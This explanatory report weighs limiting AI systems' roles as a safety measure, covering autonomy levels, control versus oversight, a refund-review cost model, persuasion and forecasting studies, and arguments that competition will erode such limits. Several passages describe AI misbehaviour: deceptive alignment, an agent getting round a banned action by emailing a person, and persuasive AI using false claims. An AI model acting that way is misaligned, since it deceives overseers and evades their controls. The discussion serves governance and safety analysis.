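# Choosing which roles AI fills as a way to make its deployment safer

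## What an AI system's role is and who decides it

An AI model is a program that, after training on large amounts of data, turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Firms now often build models into AI agents, which connect a model to tools (a web browser, a database, a payment system) so that it can work through many steps towards a goal. The same model can do very different jobs. In one office, it drafts letters that a clerk reads before posting. In another, it answers the mail, pays the bills and orders supplies, and nobody checks its work until a supplier complains. The model makes the same kinds of mistake in both offices, but in the second they take effect before anyone reviews them.

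Much research on AI safety tries to improve the model itself. A firm or a government can also choose what work the model does, without changing the model. It can keep the model out of some jobs, require a person to approve its payments, or cap what it may spend. Supporters see this as one of the main safety measures available now, while critics expect competition to erode the limits. Judging between these views requires defining a few terms, because a phrase like "human in the loop" covers very different arrangements.

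An AI system's role consists of its tasks, the actions it may take, and the human checks on it. Changing any of these changes the role, even if the software stays the same. For example, an agent that proposes refunds and one that pays them may differ by a single setting.

### Bounded, monitored and reversible roles

A role is bounded when someone has fixed its tasks, tools, data and spending in advance. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for firms using agents, gives a clear example. Bank of Singapore has a system that reads clients' tax filings and property papers and drafts a memo on where their wealth came from. Each agent does one narrow job, such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. Human reviewers approve the result.

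An agent whose only tool is a browser is a harder case, because it can do nearly anything a person can do online. An agent can also get around even a tight list of tools. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues pointed out in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, that an agent barred from some action might send a permitted email that persuades a person to take that action.

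In a monitored role, someone can see what the system does in time to intervene. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The agent is plainly monitored when it handles mid-risk requests, such as a failed connection between two systems, because an engineer must approve its diagnosis and proposed fix before anything runs. It is less clear whether the agent is monitored when it handles low-risk requests, such as password resets and access requests, which make up 60% of the total. The agent resolves these with the employee who asked, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. The audit comes too late to stop a bad decision, and an employee who wants access can't be relied on to stop the agent from granting too much. Dayos accepts this because it can undo every action the agent takes on low-risk requests.

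So the arrangement relies on reversible actions, meaning actions whose effects someone can undo with acceptable effort and expense. A rescheduled meeting is easy to move back. A bank payment may be reversible only for a while, since banks can reverse some fraudulent transfers if they catch them soon enough. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action and the effort and expense of undoing it, not on who approved it. A manager's signature, for example, does not make a wrong court filing easier to withdraw. Changing the action does help, for instance by having the agent create a pending note that a caseworker can amend before it becomes final.

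A role, as opposed to an action, is reversible if an organisation can take it away from the AI system because people or other systems can still do the work. The clerk who checks drafted letters could go back to writing them tomorrow. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a lender's loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time, and a few staff handle the failures. If a shared fault takes down every copy at once, lending stops. The lender could reopen any single loan decision, so the actions are largely reversible, but it could not quickly take the role back. A company with a full press office, by contrast, might let an agent send out press releases. Nobody can recall a release, but the staff could resume the work the same afternoon. Evidence that a firm can correct individual mistakes is therefore not evidence that it could stop using the system.

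The far end of the range is open-ended authority, the power to choose one's own tasks and means without fixed limits or case-by-case checks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, gives "make money" as an example of a high-level objective. An agent with that instruction, a bank account, a browser and no other restrictions would have open-ended authority. The top level of the scheme in *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) is a borderline case. At that level, people write policies before operation begins, and the agent then makes every decision within them. The policies are limits, but one like "keep the supply chain running at the lowest cost" rules out so little that it hardly counts as one. A useful test is whether anyone can name an action that the policy forbids and that the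 agent would otherwise have reason to take.

### What a system can do and what it may do

Zheng and colleagues score each system twice, once for what it is technically able to do and once for what the company allows. The idea comes from ordinary employment, where a junior accountant may be able to approve an invoice but still need someone else's signature.

One company describes two AI systems it uses. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can carry out a whole repair from a single instruction, but a human supervisor approves the consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt other data systems downstream. The second helps engineers who must get through about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company allows it only to advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is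 down the well. Each system runs one level below its ability. The company is reporting on its own practice and gives no figures on accidents or on how long the limits have held. Its account does show that a firm can deliberately hold a system below its ability, and can give reasons that depend on the work rather than on the model.

The gap seems to be common. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a "deployment overhang" in which users of the company's coding agent gave its models less independence than the models could handle.

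Writers disagree about whether autonomy is a capacity or a design decision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define it as the capacity to act without outside direction. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as how far an agent's makers intended it to work without its user's involvement. The difference matters for policy because a regulator or a customer can ask the makers to change a design decision, whereas a capacity increases with each stronger model. From here on, this report uses the design definition because it better suits a discussion of roles, although an agent's capability still limits how much autonomy its makers can give it.

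### Five levels of autonomy

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. The levels of driving automation are a well-known descendant. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists three current ways to grade AI agents: by how well they perform, by the agent's role, or by the role left to the user. Feng and colleagues grade by the user's role. They keep the model, its tools and the computer constant and send the same request through all five levels, asking for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

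At level 1, the user is an operator. The user plans the work, opens the browser and picks the sources. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request, and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts on a dataset. At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. If the agent runs into a paywall, the user decides what to do. The user can take over any step.

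At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user which literature deserves a closer look or whether the references are reliable. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over or edit the output directly. At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan for information only and chooses its own datasets. It stops when it needs a password or a sign-off, and before writing the report it proposes a format for the user to approve or reject. At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent takes the request and produces a finished report with code and charts. The user can read the activity log, but can influence the work only by pressing an emergency off-switch.

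Human review, in which a person checks an output or action before it takes effect, most easily turns into rubber-stamping at level 4. The loss of attention that follows many routine requests is usually called approval fatigue. Feng and colleagues also concede that levels 4 and 5 can carry much the same risk. One click of approval does not make an agent much safer if the agent can then earn money on its own.

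A single product can operate at more than one level. Staufer and colleagues placed ordinary chat at level 1 and a "deep research" mode in the same kind of product at levels 3 to 5. Business platforms often run at level 1 or 2 while an employee sets up an agent, then at levels 3 to 5 once the agent is live and an incoming email or database change triggers it. Two of the five browser agents gave users no easy way to intervene before a task was finished. A level describes a particular use, so assigning one level to a whole product can mislead.

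Measuring an agent's level is also harder than defining it. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on test tasks without help, then increasing user involvement until it reaches a set success rate. But this test could give a low level both to an agent that fails alone because it is incompetent and to one that halts because its designers made it ask first. The test therefore mixes competence with design, which their definition keeps separate.

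A description of an agent needs to cover its agency as well as its autonomy. Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends heavily on the tools the agent can use. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. One that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

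Safin and Balta accept the distinction between agency and autonomy but argue that the two should be set together. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so the less it should be able to change. On their account, an agent could scan new legislation around the clock if it can read outside sources but cannot change official records. An agent that updates those records could work if an official triggers each step. They sketch this trade-off without measurements, but the reasoning is sound. Bounding a role mostly limits agency and monitoring it mostly limits autonomy, so a firm that loosens either control has reason to tighten the other.

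### Control and oversight

Regulations often blur two kinds of human checks, control and oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates them. Control is part of running the system. It acts before or during operation to prevent failures, through measures such as a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment), a hard spending limit, or a person who must approve a payment. Oversight comes after the fact or sits at the level of policy and governance, and includes audits, accident reports, appeals and liability. It finds failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one.

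Manheim and Homewood's hard case is a factory line with a quality inspector at the end. If the system is just the machines, the inspector provides oversight by catching their bad output afterwards. If the system is the whole factory, the inspector is part of its control, since the faulty product never leaves the building. Manheim and Homewood let management choose between these views, provided it documents the choice. Their distinction between oversight and control is not perfectly clear, since they call it "active oversight" when a person watches in real time and steps in. They do say that oversight can prevent harm only if it can trigger some form of control.

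A person can supervise a system and stop it when necessary only if it runs slowly enough to follow and the person understands what it is doing. Fuel injection in a car engine runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers build the limits in. A programmer may have plenty of time to read code that a language model wrote for a complex system, but Manheim and Homewood doubt that supervising such changes as they happen means much, because even the system's developers often cannot tell what a change will do.

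### Who sets the role, and with what

Several parties help decide an AI system's role. The developer builds the model and can train limits into it. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work, connects the tools, writes the standing instructions and can hard-code what the agent may not do. Shavit and colleagues suggest, for example, that an agent could "time out" until a person reauthorises it. IMDA makes senior leaders in the deploying firm responsible for the list of permitted uses, and product teams responsible for building the limits. It also advises those teams to remove a tool rather than tell the agent not to use it.

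A buyer can influence an AI system's role through its contract with the supplier. IMDA recommends seeking terms on security, performance and data protection, and using the product more narrowly if the supplier cannot offer sufficient terms. The drug company MSD goes further and by default confines agents in purchased software to the vendor's own system. Often neither buyer nor supplier has full information. With the business agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, the platform provider could not foresee every use, and the customer could not inspect the model.

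Legislators use statutes and licences to set an AI system's role. Safin and Balta point to European data-protection law, which limits the data a system may use, and to the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight for high-risk uses. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate". An independent body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may run, and the developer would have to renew the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings changed.

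Courts and insurers influence an AI system's role indirectly. A court decides who pays after harm has occurred. An insurer sets a premium or writes a condition into the policy, such as covering only payments that a person approved. Neither needs to know anything about levels of autonomy. Shavit and colleagues mention both only briefly, but they state the underlying principle that accountability should give somebody a reason to prevent harm, so at least one person or legal entity should answer for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes.

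### When a firm drops human review

The same white paper warns that monitoring costs money and that deployers in competitive markets may do less of it so they can charge less than their competitors. A simple model with invented figures illustrates how that pressure interacts with the instruments above.

Suppose a company's agent handles 100,000 refunds a year, and a clerk reviews each one before payment at a cost of $2. Without the clerk, 50 more serious errors get through each year, and each costs somebody $5,000. (These are only the errors that clerks would catch; real reviewers miss some.) The company drops review when

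n × c > s × e × L

where n is the number of refunds reviewed, c the cost of each review, s the share of the loss that the company bears, e the number of extra errors without review, and L the loss from each error.

Review costs $200,000 and prevents errors expected to cost $250,000, so it is worth having for everyone taken together. But if the company bears only 40% of the loss, because the rest falls on customers and suppliers and the law leaves it there, the company gains by dropping review. It saves $200,000 and expects to lose $100,000, while the others expect to lose $150,000. Keeping review saves the company money only if it bears more than 80% of the loss. On the five-level scale, dropping review moves the refund agent from level 4 to level 5.

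| Instrument | Term it changes | Effect on the refund decision |
|---|---|---|
| Liability statute or court judgment | Raises s | Above 80%, the company keeps review |
| Contract that makes the company repay its customers' losses | Raises s | Same effect, by agreement |
| Insurance at a flat premium | Lowers s | A company that bore the whole loss now has reason to drop review |
| Insurance that pays only for reviewed refunds | Puts s back up for unreviewed refunds | Restores the reason to keep review |
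| Statute, licence or purchasing rule that requires review | Adds an expected penalty to the right-hand side | At a 40% share, the penalty must exceed $100,000 a year |
| Developer's more accurate model | Lowers e | Below 40 extra errors, even a company that bears the whole loss drops review |
| Deployer's cap on refunds, or a delay before payment | Lowers L | Below $4,000 per error, the same |
| Better review software | Lowers c | Below $1 per refund, a company with a 40% share keeps review |

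The deployer can also lower n by reviewing only some actions. IMDA gives the example of requiring approval only for payments above a set amount. If all 50 serious errors are among the 10,000 largest refunds, reviewing only those refunds costs $20,000, and even the company with a 40% share has good reason to do it. Much of the apparent conflict between cost and safety may come from reviewing either everything or nothing.

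If a more accurate model makes 39 extra errors instead of 50, the total loss falls to $195,000, and review no longer pays for itself even when the company bears the whole loss. Dropping review is an example of role widening, the growth of a system's tasks, powers or independence beyond what its deployer first set. Nobody has behaved badly here, and on these figures it is the right decision. But the figures are yearly averages, so they would not show a single fault that paid out thousands of false refunds in one afternoon. The calculation also counts the clerks' wages only as a saving, although the clerks are the people who could have taken the work back.

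## The case for limiting roles as a main safety measure

A company that keeps clerks on its refund desk is betting that an unreliable system does little damage if its role gives it little to do damage with. The argument for making that bet a main safety measure, and not just a stopgap until better models arrive, has four premises:

1. An AI system needs power, as well as capability, to do serious harm.
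2. People grant AI systems the power they have.
3. People can limit what they grant.
4. Limited grants still yield most of the benefit of using AI.

If all four hold, firms and governments can prevent most serious harm with only modest sacrifices, even if nobody learns to make models fully trustworthy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view in detail in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

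### Power as well as capability

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. A chess program is far more capable at chess than any human, but it can change only the position on a board. People who fear a loss of control expect AI systems to gain power as they become more capable, until nobody can stop them. Many of them doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to ensure that a powerful system would have safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems will probably keep becoming more capable, but they want to prevent those systems from gaining power as a result.

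They also argue against leaving safety to the model, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model lacks. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot determine whether the email is for a marketing campaign or a fraud. Access to the user's files and history could improve its judgment, but would create new dangers, such as the theft of personal data. They would rather put the main defences where the harm would occur, such as in email filters and browser protections. They still credit safety training with making models' outputs less harmful.

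If power means the ability to change things, the premise is close to true by definition, but it is hard to decide what counts as power. A system that can only produce text can still change things, because people act on what they read. Shavit and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that gets around a ban by emailing someone who is free to act. Even a chat window therefore gives a system some power, and how much depends on how persuasive the system is.

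### Who grants the power

Somebody has to connect an AI system to a bank account or give it a password. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to grant such access gradually, because a system must show that it works in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make consequential decisions.

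A system might behave well in minor tasks and badly once it had more power, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. If it can tell minor tasks from major ones, a good record on the minor ones is weak evidence of how it would behave on the major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help catch it. They may be right, but their argument then depends on detection methods, and role limits were supposed to make that kind of technical work on models less urgent.

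People can also give AI power without deciding to. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an "ever-present temptation" to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end, though they expect the added risk to discourage it. A system might also find access that nobody meant to give it, such as a password left in a shared file, and then the premise that AI has only the power people give it would be false.

### Limits short of approving every action

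Most of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor recommend come from older kinds of engineering. Under the cybersecurity principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires, so an agent that books meetings can open the calendar but not the payroll. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, for instance by switching to a fixed rule. A circuit breaker halts operations when some measure crosses a threshold. Financial markets added new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part.

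Narayanan and Kapoor add auditing, which checks before deployment or at intervals whether a system does what it should, and live monitoring, which brings in a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. Designers can also make actions reversible, or train a system to pass uncertain and risky decisions to a person. Narayanan and Kapoor call all these measures control, whereas Manheim and Homewood would class the periodic audits as oversight.

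Proponents of limiting roles have little faith in requiring a person to approve every action. They argue that in most settings this removes much of the benefit of automation, so either reviewers start approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins the business. Their case never relied on constant review, so evidence that human reviewers miss errors weakens it less than it might seem.

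They also want regulation to give credit for arrangements between full automation and constant human approval. If a law distinguishes only "fully automated" decisions from the rest, a firm with good monitoring faces the same burden as one with none. Similarly, labelling a whole sector such as insurance high-risk would put a system that decides claims in the same category as one that reads scanned forms. Both complaints are reasons for regulators to consider an AI system's role and not only its industry.

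Auditing is the weakest item on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, as one of their own examples shows. The health-records company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Its training inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why AI spreads slowly in medicine, but it is also a reason to prefer least privilege and fail-safes to auditing, because they can limit the damage from a fault that no tester thought to look for.

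### What limited roles give up

The premise about benefits may matter most, since firms will readily accept limits if they lose little by them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in most work, people using AI will do about as well as AI alone. They say computers beat people at chess largely through speed, which few real tasks need. When a task does need it, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers give the fast part to a narrow automatic tool and people keep control of the whole. In many other areas, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already near that limit.

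Based on this view, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The forecasting prediction has nearly failed. An AI won the seasonal cup on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, for the first time in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The cup's questions cover a wide variety of events. Wilson (2026) tested AI against professionals more directly in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, by comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. When Wilson ranked people and bots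 individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier.

Results on ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records and finds the results more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead. The human predictions date from 2024, however, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

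Read strictly, the prediction still holds, because none of these results puts AI clearly ahead of a trained team. If chance sets the limit, the bots should now level off near the professionals; otherwise, they should soon pull ahead. The latest change in the gap, from 1.25 points in spring to 0.26 in summer, is too small to show which is happening. But even a tie creates a problem for role limits, because a firm whose bots match its forecasters needs a reason other than accuracy to keep the forecasters, such as wanting people who could take the work back.

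The persuasion results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, had been paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. In a later experiment, AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a chat about a neutral topic, while a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

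Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted tests of this kind in advance. Participants lose nothing by changing a rating, and people often give to charity willingly, so neither result shows that AI can talk people into acting against their own interests. That is a fair defence of their prediction as worded, but the prediction would then be hard to test ethically with high stakes.

Their claim that speed rarely matters is weaker. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, and they still trailed by 4.1 points. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The unrestricted AI was probably more persuasive because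 it made more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation compared with about 12 for the restricted version. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

A simple limit on length and pace, which a deployer could set without changing the model, removed the AI's entire advantage. That supports the premise that people can limit an AI system's power. It counts against the premise that they can do so with little loss of usefulness, because participants rated the slowed system about 12 points lower both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. In this case, the abilities that made the system useful were largely the same ones that made it worrying.

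Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control would be much easier if concerns about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded, and they no longer look unfounded. It is unclear how far the finding extends, because the AI was instructed to persuade, the participants were online volunteers, and most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. An official with a checklist may be harder to persuade. Still, the results are a reason to rely somewhat less on limits that depend on the judgment of a person talking to the system, and somewhat more on limits built into software. Persuasion has no effect on a spending cap enforced by software, although a system might persuade the manager who sets the cap.

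### Whether markets favour controlled AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main thing keeping people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They want regulation where market forces fall short. They acknowledge that competition has often made industries less safe, citing steamboats, mining and meatpacking. In their account, firms in those industries could pass the costs of poor safety on to others, and the race to cut corners ended once regulation made the firms bear those costs. They see self-driving cars as a recent case in which the more careful company did better.

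Social media is their counterexample. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the failure to a product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms have done, so the companies behind them have had less reason to be careful. The refund model has a similar result, since the company keeps review only if it bears most of the loss. The market argument is therefore convincing for roles where errors are visible and the deployer pays for them. It is much weaker where the harm is diffuse or slow to appear, and critics think competition will erode the limits in any case.

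Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics. This is a large exception, since armed forces may give AI unusually dangerous powers, and a general who fears losing a war has different incentives from a company that fears losing customers. They give no reason to expect that military users will keep AI in limited roles.

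### Other places to draw the line

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, meaning, roughly, systems that can write and run their own code without limits set in advance. They think the risk to people rises as users give up more control, and that systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. One advantage of their rule over Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is that it does not require a new judgment about each use. But what the rule prohibits depends on what counts as a limit. It would allow a coding agent that writes and runs programs inside a sealed environment, but the same agent with an open internet connection and one vague written policy is much harder to classify.

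The engineer Eric Drexler proposes dividing consequential work among separate AI roles, an arrangement he calls a role architecture. Some systems propose plans, others evaluate them, people choose one, and further systems carry it out in steps that people can review and revise. Suppose a water company needs to replace its oldest pipes. One system drafts several schedules, a second estimates the costs, and a third looks for ways each schedule could fail. An engineer picks a schedule, and another system orders parts for the first month only. Each system handles a short task with set inputs and a set range of actions, then starts afresh on the next. The arrangement can work with imperfect models because no single proposal or action carries high stakes.

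Drexler also answers the complaint that such divisions are expensive. Human specialists need years of training and separate salaries, but one general model can fill many roles with little more than a change of instructions. However, if the same model drafts the schedules and checks them, it may miss the same faults in both roles. Long-term memory is another difficulty because it lets one task influence the next, and Drexler suggests storing it in a form that people can inspect. The design also cannot stop someone else from combining the same models into an agent without such divisions.

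In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building the limit into the AI itself. Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. It could help with research, or act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another system's proposed action would cause harm. If having no goals kept the system from working around its limits, this design would give more protection than an outside restriction. But someone could write a short program that repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what to do next and carries out the answer. The combination would behave as an agent, so even this proposal needs limits on how people deploy it.

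### Steering AI towards helping workers

Several economists also want to influence which jobs AI does, but because of its effects on workers. Daron Acemoglu argues that firms often automate work even when the machine is barely more productive than the worker, partly because tax systems favour equipment over wages. Erik Brynjolfsson warns that AI designed to imitate people makes workers easier to replace and weakens their bargaining power, whereas AI that extends what people can do keeps their labour valuable. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that if a government cannot cheaply compensate the people who lose from a new technology, it may do better to encourage innovation that increases demand for labour.

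Their concern is who gains and loses income, while the safety argument is about what an AI system can damage and whether anyone can stop it. A warehouse robot that only sorts parcels behind a fence, with an off-switch nearby, could be very safe and still put many people out of work. A trading agent that let one trader manage a hundred times as much money might raise the trader's pay while making a serious accident more likely. The two aims coincide when AI helps skilled workers, because this tends to keep them employed and in practice, so the organisation still has people who can take a role back from the AI.

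### Organisations that already limit AI

Some organisations with much to lose from errors already keep AI in narrow roles. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about how their organisations use generative AI in software. Several safety-critical organisations deliberately limited it to completing small pieces of code inside components that people had defined. One interviewee designs driver-assistance software for cars, where the target is at most one failure in 100 million hours. He said that, except for very limited uses, "we don't have trustworthiness at all", and that methods for proving such systems safe lag several steps behind their deployment.

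A retail bank in the study requires human involvement in all its AI systems, which may assist people but may not act on their own. Its engineering lead conceded that this holds back some of the value, and described it as a deliberate trade for lower risk. The bank does not seem to think it gets nearly all the benefit. An airline-planning developer pointed to another drawback of limits. In that work, AI is most valuable for repairing crew schedules in real time, when decisions take seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning, when people would have plenty of time to check it.

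Another interviewee, a consultant on underwater vehicles, said that engineers gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. In a trial, it went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. The fail-safe worked, but the engineers should have repeated the tests before the trial.

Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, so the study cannot show how common such limits are, and it relies on what people said about their own organisations. The differences between sectors are still informative. In the safety-critical and regulated group, the rules came largely from regulators and standards bodies. The business-software firms mostly had to create their own, and they gave AI much more authority over software development, though generally little in the finished products. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that organisations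 can limit AI, but suggests that those limits may depend more on regulation than they expect.

At a national government ministry, about 94% of development staff used generative AI every day while the ministry was still writing its policies, but it prohibited giving the model citizens' raw personal data. At the defence company, national law requires a human to take responsibility for lethal decisions. The architect there said that the law, not the technology, kept people in that role, and expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict.

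## The case that role limits will not last

Critics expect business competition to weaken role limits in peacetime, much as the defence company's architect expected war to weaken them. Some critics worry instead that people could lose influence even if every limit held, or that a capable enough system would not stay inside any role.

### Why agents might displace tools

The economic argument comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, they deny that anyone can really choose between agents that take over entire jobs and tools that help people do them. Tools have an advantage for now because AI still has gaps that people must fill. But the founders argue that agents will be far more competitive in the long run, so somebody will build them.

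Barnett and colleagues use cleaning as an example. A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm speeds up the work, but a person still has to be in the room. A humanoid robot that cleans by itself doesn't need a person there, so a manufacturer could build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same logic applies to virtually every job.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that there are technical as well as commercial reasons to build agents. A tool AI only computes an answer, and a person decides whether to act on it. An agent saves the time that person would take. It can also choose what to look up, which test to run and how long to keep working, and it can learn from the results, so Branwen expected agents to become better than tools at the thinking itself. Even a firm that wanted only good advice would then have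 a reason to build an agent. The "deep research" products now on sale fit this prediction, since they run their own web searches to write better reports.

Some invented figures show where the cleaning argument applies and where it doesn't. A cleaner who earns $20 an hour and vacuums two rooms an hour costs $10 a room, so a robot that does a room for $6 wins the business. A better tool that lets the cleaner do four rooms an hour cuts the cost to $5 and wins the business back until robots get cheaper again. Because the cleaner's wages are always part of the cost, better tools can keep up only by using less and less of the cleaner's time. But if a supervisor on the same wage watches 100 robots, each cleaning one room an hour, and can stop any of them, the supervision adds only 20 cents a room. Keeping the robots out of locked offices adds almost nothing to the cost.

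Competition should therefore put heavy pressure on roles in which a person does part of every task or approves every action, and much less on restricted access, spending caps and supervision of many systems at once. Narayanan and Kapoor had already given up on constant approval. Barnett and colleagues argue mainly about who does the work, and a robot that does all the cleaning can still have a bounded role. Their argument is stronger where the limit blocks the most valuable use, as with the airline schedules that need repair within seconds.

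### Substitutes

Barnett and colleagues expect attempts to hold back agents to fail, judging by how societies have treated other technologies. They argue that a society can restrain a technology easily only when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. Governments could regulate nuclear power heavily because people could still heat their homes with coal, oil, gas or hydroelectricity. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

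Barnett and colleagues also cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers defeated by carrying designs abroad, and American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. They argue that human cloning, an apparent exception, would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. They expect AI to bring large gains quickly, leaving any nation that refuses it far behind.

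Luke Drago wrote a point-by-point reply, *Technocalvinism*. He is a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person. His main counterexample is renewable energy. Fossil fuels long had no good substitute, so governments and investors funded one before it could compete, and the cost of solar power fell as production grew. Drago hopes for something similar with AI that assists people. He expects workers to pay for tools that keep them employable, and he thinks the makers of those tools could improve them faster because they would have more customers than firms selling automation to large companies. He also favours powerful narrow systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, over general agents.

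Renewable energy shows that people can create a substitute where none existed, but it is a less helpful precedent for the price of assistance, because solar panels and coal plants deliver the same electricity and neither needs a worker for each unit sold. Drago also relied on the poor quality of agents in 2025, which he described as stumbling, and agents have improved a great deal since. He recognizes that time matters, because if many people lose their jobs, they can no longer afford the tools that would have kept them employed, and the market he is counting on shrinks.

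Drago's complaint about the logic of the Mechanize essay is more convincing. Barnett and colleagues do not say in advance how large or quick an advantage must be before nobody can resist it, so whenever a society leaves a technology alone, they can say the advantage was too small or too slow. Drago points to Mesoamerican peoples, who put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, although handcarts would have been useful. Barnett and colleagues could answer that those peoples did not face rivals with carts until the Spanish arrived. That may be right, but then the outcome depends on competition, which governments can sometimes influence, and not on the technology alone.

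Drago also finds it telling that a company is recruiting people to achieve a goal it calls inevitable. This is a weak argument, since Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want the goal achieved sooner. Both sides are also working to build the future they each predict.

### Preventing an invention and limiting its uses

Barnett and colleagues think societies cannot forgo a transformative technology, but they concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Role limits require no more than that. For example, a bank can require its AI agent to ask before paying a supplier without preventing anyone from inventing agents.

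Their main example of the difference is nuclear weapons. Governments failed to prevent the invention or spread of these weapons, yet no state has used one in war since 1945, and the world's stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths since its peak in the 1980s. But the comparison makes role limits look easier to maintain than they are. A government that launches a nuclear missile risks retaliation, whereas a firm that lets its agent pay suppliers without review saves money every day and risks an occasional bad invoice. Firms need some other penalty to restrain them, and in the refund model that penalty has to exceed the cost of review.

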